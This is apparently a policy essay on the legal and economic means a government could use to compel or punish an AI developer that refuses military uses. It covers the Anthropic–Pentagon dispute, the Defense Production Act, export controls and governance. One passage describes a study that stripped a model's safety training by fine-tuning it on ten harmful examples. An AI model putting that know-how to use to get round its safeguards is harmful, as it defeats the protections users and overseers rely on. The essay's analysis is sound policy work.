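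Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude is worth 20 to the Pentagon and a competitor's model is worth 17. Coercion would gain the Pentagon only 3 over switching suppliers, so if its drawbacks amount to 10, the Pentagon should switch. If a steward's system is worth 1,000 and the next best is worth 20, coercion gains 980 and is worthwhile even with drawbacks of 900. A refusal is therefore safest when it makes the least difference, because the government can get what it wants from another supplier. When there is no good substitute, a refusal could actually stop the government, which then has far more reason to prevent it.

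The events of February 2026 fit this pattern. On a Tuesday, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act. By Friday, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped that threat in favour of the designation and the ban. OpenAI announced its agreement the same day. Officials may have had other reasons for the change, but they had less need to compel Anthropic once a competitor was ready to sell.

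A government that depends on one supplier can also make a better case to a judge. Thayer criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an important supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon could reduce that uncertainty by buying from someone else, but Thayer's argument would be much stronger if there were no other supplier.

Mythos is some evidence the other way, because officials negotiated for it despite the designation. Coercion is also riskier when a government needs people as well as a product. It might seize a copy of a model, but it would still want the engineers who could build the next one, and they could resign. A steward could use that to bargain over how the government used its system, but would find it harder to keep the government out altogether.

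### What the Defense Production Act could force

The Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a supplier's other orders, make a company accept contracts, and control how it allocates its goods and services. The Pentagon estimated in 2020 that it used the first power about 300,000 times a year. If an AI developer were short of computing capacity, that power would require it to serve the military before other customers.

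The government used the broader allocation power to ration metals such as aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the highest military appeals court, who found that presidents had barely used the power since Korea.

If the government ordered a developer to supply its existing model without usage limits, it would argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms, and that the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The developer would reply that the limits were part of the product, and that it did not sell the unrestricted version to anyone.

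Federal regulations give the developer some support because a company may normally reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But both exceptions apply only "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise", in Rozenshtein's paraphrase, so the executive can remove them. Anthropic would also have to explain why its limits were essential to Claude when it had dropped most of its other restrictions for the Pentagon. The government probably has the slightly better argument here.

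An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend. A model with its safety training removed looks like a new product, and Baker argues that Congress should have said clearly if it meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily sell. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of executive claims to sweeping powers under vague statutes. The government's best reply is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

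Rozenshtein compares retraining with the software the FBI wanted from Apple. The government would start from a stronger position than it had against Apple, because the Defense Production Act, unlike the All Writs Act, expressly grants powers of compulsion. But the developer could add a free-speech argument. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some choices about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression. If training a model is a similar editorial choice, an order to remove the model's values might compel the developer to express views it rejects. Several justices doubted how far this principle extends, so a steward could not count on this argument.

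Wilfully disobeying the Act is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a large company, but the government could also ask a court to order compliance, and a judge could then impose much larger fines for contempt. If a company obeys, the Act also protects it from claims for damages. A steward ordered under the Act to break a promise to its users therefore could not easily cite the threat of their lawsuits as a reason to refuse.

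These powers were due to expire at the end of September 2026 unless Congress extended them, as it has many times before. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. The year before, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The government would therefore probably need new legislation to take over a steward outright, unless it found another legal route.

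### Other ways to press a steward

Export controls have already worked faster than any court case. In June 2026, a single directive made Anthropic shut off its two newest models. The directive followed a tip to the government from Amazon, which the technology writer Masnick (2026) describes as one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the statute companies usually use to challenge federal agencies, so a firm has fewer grounds to sue over them than Anthropic had to sue the Pentagon.

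The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so, read literally, it would have denied Anthropic's own foreign engineers access to models they had helped build. A steward that recruited worldwide to reflect the people it claimed to serve would be especially vulnerable to such an order.

Secrecy would deprive a steward of publicity and allies. Surveillance orders can already forbid a company to disclose them, and a 1951 law lets the government order that an invention in a patent application be kept secret. More than 5,000 such patent orders have been in force in recent years. They would not automatically cover a model that nobody tried to patent, but a developer doing classified work has other secrecy duties that could prevent it from explaining publicly what it had refused.

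The United States does not yet require a general licence to release an advanced model. Transformer reported in December 2026 that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before release. A licence is worth considering because it could prevent disasters, but it would also let officials punish a firm's refusal indirectly by delaying approval of an unrelated product. The firm would struggle to prove the motive if officials could point to a plausible safety concern.

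A steward also needs chips and a lot of electricity. The government could use priority orders to put other equipment buyers ahead of the steward, and the Energy Department can direct the supply of electricity in an emergency. No American government is known to have used either power to punish an AI developer. But Hegseth's order to contractors, read literally, would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which provide much of its computing. A data centre is too large to hide or move, so a steward could do little to protect itself once its suppliers obeyed the government.

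### Where should a steward put its limits?

A developer can write its limits into a contract, train them into the model, or keep the model on its own computers and decide what to run.

Contractual limits are the easiest kind to explain to a customer, but also the easiest for the customer to break. The Pentagon could have ignored Anthropic's two limits without the company finding out. The law firm Jones Walker argues that safety built into a system constrains behaviour under pressure, while contractual language alone often does not. That is true of enforcement, but a contract still gives the developer evidence for a court and lets both sides know in advance what they disagree about.

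Trained limits stay in the model after delivery, and the customer cannot simply ignore them. They are also less precise than contract terms, because Anthropic trains Claude partly on "high-level principles and values", a phrase of Amodei's that the D.C. Circuit quotes. Such principles may cover a dangerous request that nobody foresaw, but they may also block a request that the contract allowed.

Training also gives little protection against a government that holds the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from one of OpenAI's models by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Newer models may be harder to change, but a government with the weights could keep trying without having to order the developer to retrain anything.

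A developer can avoid that problem by keeping control of the model instead of giving the government a copy. It can then watch for forbidden uses and stop them. OpenAI chose a version of this arrangement when it kept its models in the cloud and its own safeguards running. But the arrangement also lets the developer switch the system off during a battle, which is the power that worries a military most.

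Delivering finished copies is a compromise. The government can rely on the version it has tested, while the developer keeps some influence because that version will go out of date. If AI changes as quickly as Judge Katsas expects, the government will need the developer's agreement again within months.

### What "manipulate" means for trained limits

The D.C. Circuit's September ruling makes this choice harder because it treated training a model to decline tasks as manipulation, whatever the developer's motive. CCIA reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow".

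Those definitions even more clearly fit a developer that blocks forbidden requests on its own servers, because it denies the function directly. A limit that exists only in writing is probably the safest under this ruling, but gives the least protection against a government that decides to break it.

The ruling also makes candour riskier for developers. The D.C. Circuit majority cited Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude as support for excluding the company. Developers ought to tell military customers what their models will refuse to do, but they now know the customer may use the answer against them.

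The court let the Pentagon exclude a product from its supply chain, but it did not make trained limits illegal or order Anthropic to remove them. A steward with plenty of other customers could therefore accept the exclusion and keep training its models as it wished. The majority also based its decision on the facts of this dispute. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might stop Claude from performing work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. A developer that had never quarrelled with the Pentagon would be harder to exclude on that ground.

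However, almost any developer could look untrustworthy once it refused something. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said the difference was that it could not trust Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in its petition for rehearing that the D.C. Circuit's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power". Anthropic added "and others" because the statute lets the heads of other agencies use the same power. "Unchecked" is too strong, since each exclusion still requires written findings.

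### Does special governance make refusal likelier?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, and each has a body that is supposed to protect its mission from investors. This should make it easier for them to turn down profitable work, but it does less for the people a refusal would protect. Delaware law requires the directors of such companies to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit, but they owe no duty to the people who would benefit. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so a foreigner under surveillance by an American agency could not make Anthropic's board keep its promise to humanity.

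Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion. The two special shares it had planned would make it hard for new investors to replace directors who refused a government contract. Its securities filing had also warned investors about the dispute with the Pentagon, so those who read the warning before buying would find it hard to claim that the company had hidden the risk of another such dispute.

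Going public did give the government a new way to hurt Anthropic. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. If a threat from the president cut that value by 5 percent, shareholders would lose almost $88 billion, more than 400 times the full value of the Pentagon agreement. The founders could ignore the loss when they voted, but many employees are paid partly in shares and might be less willing to ignore it.

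Anthropic's structure may not have caused its refusal. In its account of the negotiations, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes Amodei explaining the limits and rejecting the ultimatum, but does not mention the trust. He might have done the same at an ordinary company. The structure may still have helped by attracting people who cared about the mission and by assuring him that investors could not remove him for refusing.

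OpenAI had a similar structure and made a different decision. When it reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept about 26 percent of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. The company also promised Delaware's attorney general that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. Four months later, OpenAI accepted an all-lawful-uses clause. The foundation may have believed that OpenAI's technical safeguards served the mission better than refusing. It was also poorly placed to check the company independently, since the two boards initially had nearly the same members.

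A company can also give up its special status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had stopped being a benefit corporation in 2024, well before it accepted the Pentagon's terms. There are few companies to compare, but the evidence suggests that special governance gives leaders more freedom to refuse without making them want to.

None of these arrangements puts a steward beyond its home state's reach. Trustees from other countries might give foreigners more of a voice, but another order like June's could bar those trustees from using the model they were supposed to oversee. If the government could buy or seize the shares that control the board, as Porcaro suggested, it could appoint directors who agreed with it.

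### Government evaluators inside the companies

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies on 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

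Outside auditors could help a steward that wanted to refuse its government. If a respected auditor had confirmed that a model contained no hidden restrictions, the government would find it harder to justify excluding the developer out of fear of sabotage. But a voluntary accord gives a company no right to refuse, and a company that had just signed one with the president might hesitate to quarrel with him publicly.

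The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer, it would also let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast their capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Federal inspectors already work full time at each US nuclear power plant in a similar arrangement. The public has a strong interest in knowing whether a company is building something dangerous, and evaluators who saw a model during development might catch problems that a test before release would miss.

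The evaluators would also learn what a steward could do, perhaps before its customers did. They would belong to a new regulator in the department that issued the June directive, which shows how quickly the government can act on a report about a model. Congress could reduce the danger by forbidding the regulator to share what it learned with military buyers, though such a rule might not survive an emergency.

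Another part of the draft would make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties, which might give them more reason to refuse. A company that might have to pay for an autonomous weapon's mistakes would have a commercial reason to keep the weapon off the market until it was reliable. American courts already protect military contractors from some such claims, so the effect would depend on whether Congress removed that protection.

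### Predictions

The percentages are rough judgements, since a handful of cases cannot support precise ones. They concern developers whose home state is the United States.

1. If a capable competitor is willing to sell, the government will get most of what one developer refused within a year (90 percent). It managed this with both Maven and Claude. A government that searched for a year and then publicly gave up would count against the prediction.

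2. A steward will obey an order once it has no appeals left (85 percent). Apple, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all stayed within the law, and Yahoo gave in while its appeal was still pending. The clearest contrary evidence would be executives who went to prison, or a company that destroyed its model, to avoid complying.

3. If only one developer can supply something the government considers vital, and it refuses, the government will try to compel it within a year (70 percent). Microsoft's case ended that way, and Hegseth threatened compulsion before he had a replacement for Claude. The talks over Mythos are a reason for doubt. If officials were still only bargaining a year after a clear refusal, the prediction would have failed.

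4. A court that had to decide would let the government use the Defense Production Act to obtain an existing model without its contractual limits (60 percent), but would not let it force a developer to retrain one (65 percent). The broad wording on conditions helps the government with an existing product and helps it much less with a new one. An appeals court ruling that usage limits are part of the product would count against the first forecast, and one that treated retraining as an ordinary service would count against the second.

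5. The next limit on surveillance that a developer wins from the Pentagon will protect Americans and leave out most foreigners (85 percent). Anthropic and OpenAI both drew the line there, and foreign intelligence is a large part of what the Pentagon wants to buy. A published contract that banned mass surveillance of people in any country would be strong evidence against this.

6. Developers will give military customers models that refuse less than the public versions do (80 percent). Ordinary refusals already caused trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the D.C. Circuit has now made them a legal risk as well. The prediction would look wrong if the full court adopted Judge Henderson's reading and developers then sold the Pentagon the same models as everyone else.

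7. Special governance will make developers somewhat more likely to decline work they can lawfully refuse (60 percent), but will rarely lead them to defy compulsion (85 percent). It protects directors from investors and gives them no immunity from the state. If public benefit corporations accepted unrestricted contracts as readily as ordinary companies over the next several disputes, the first forecast would be wrong. The second would be in trouble if a trust or foundation replaced executives for obeying a lawful order against foreigners, and the new ones then refused.
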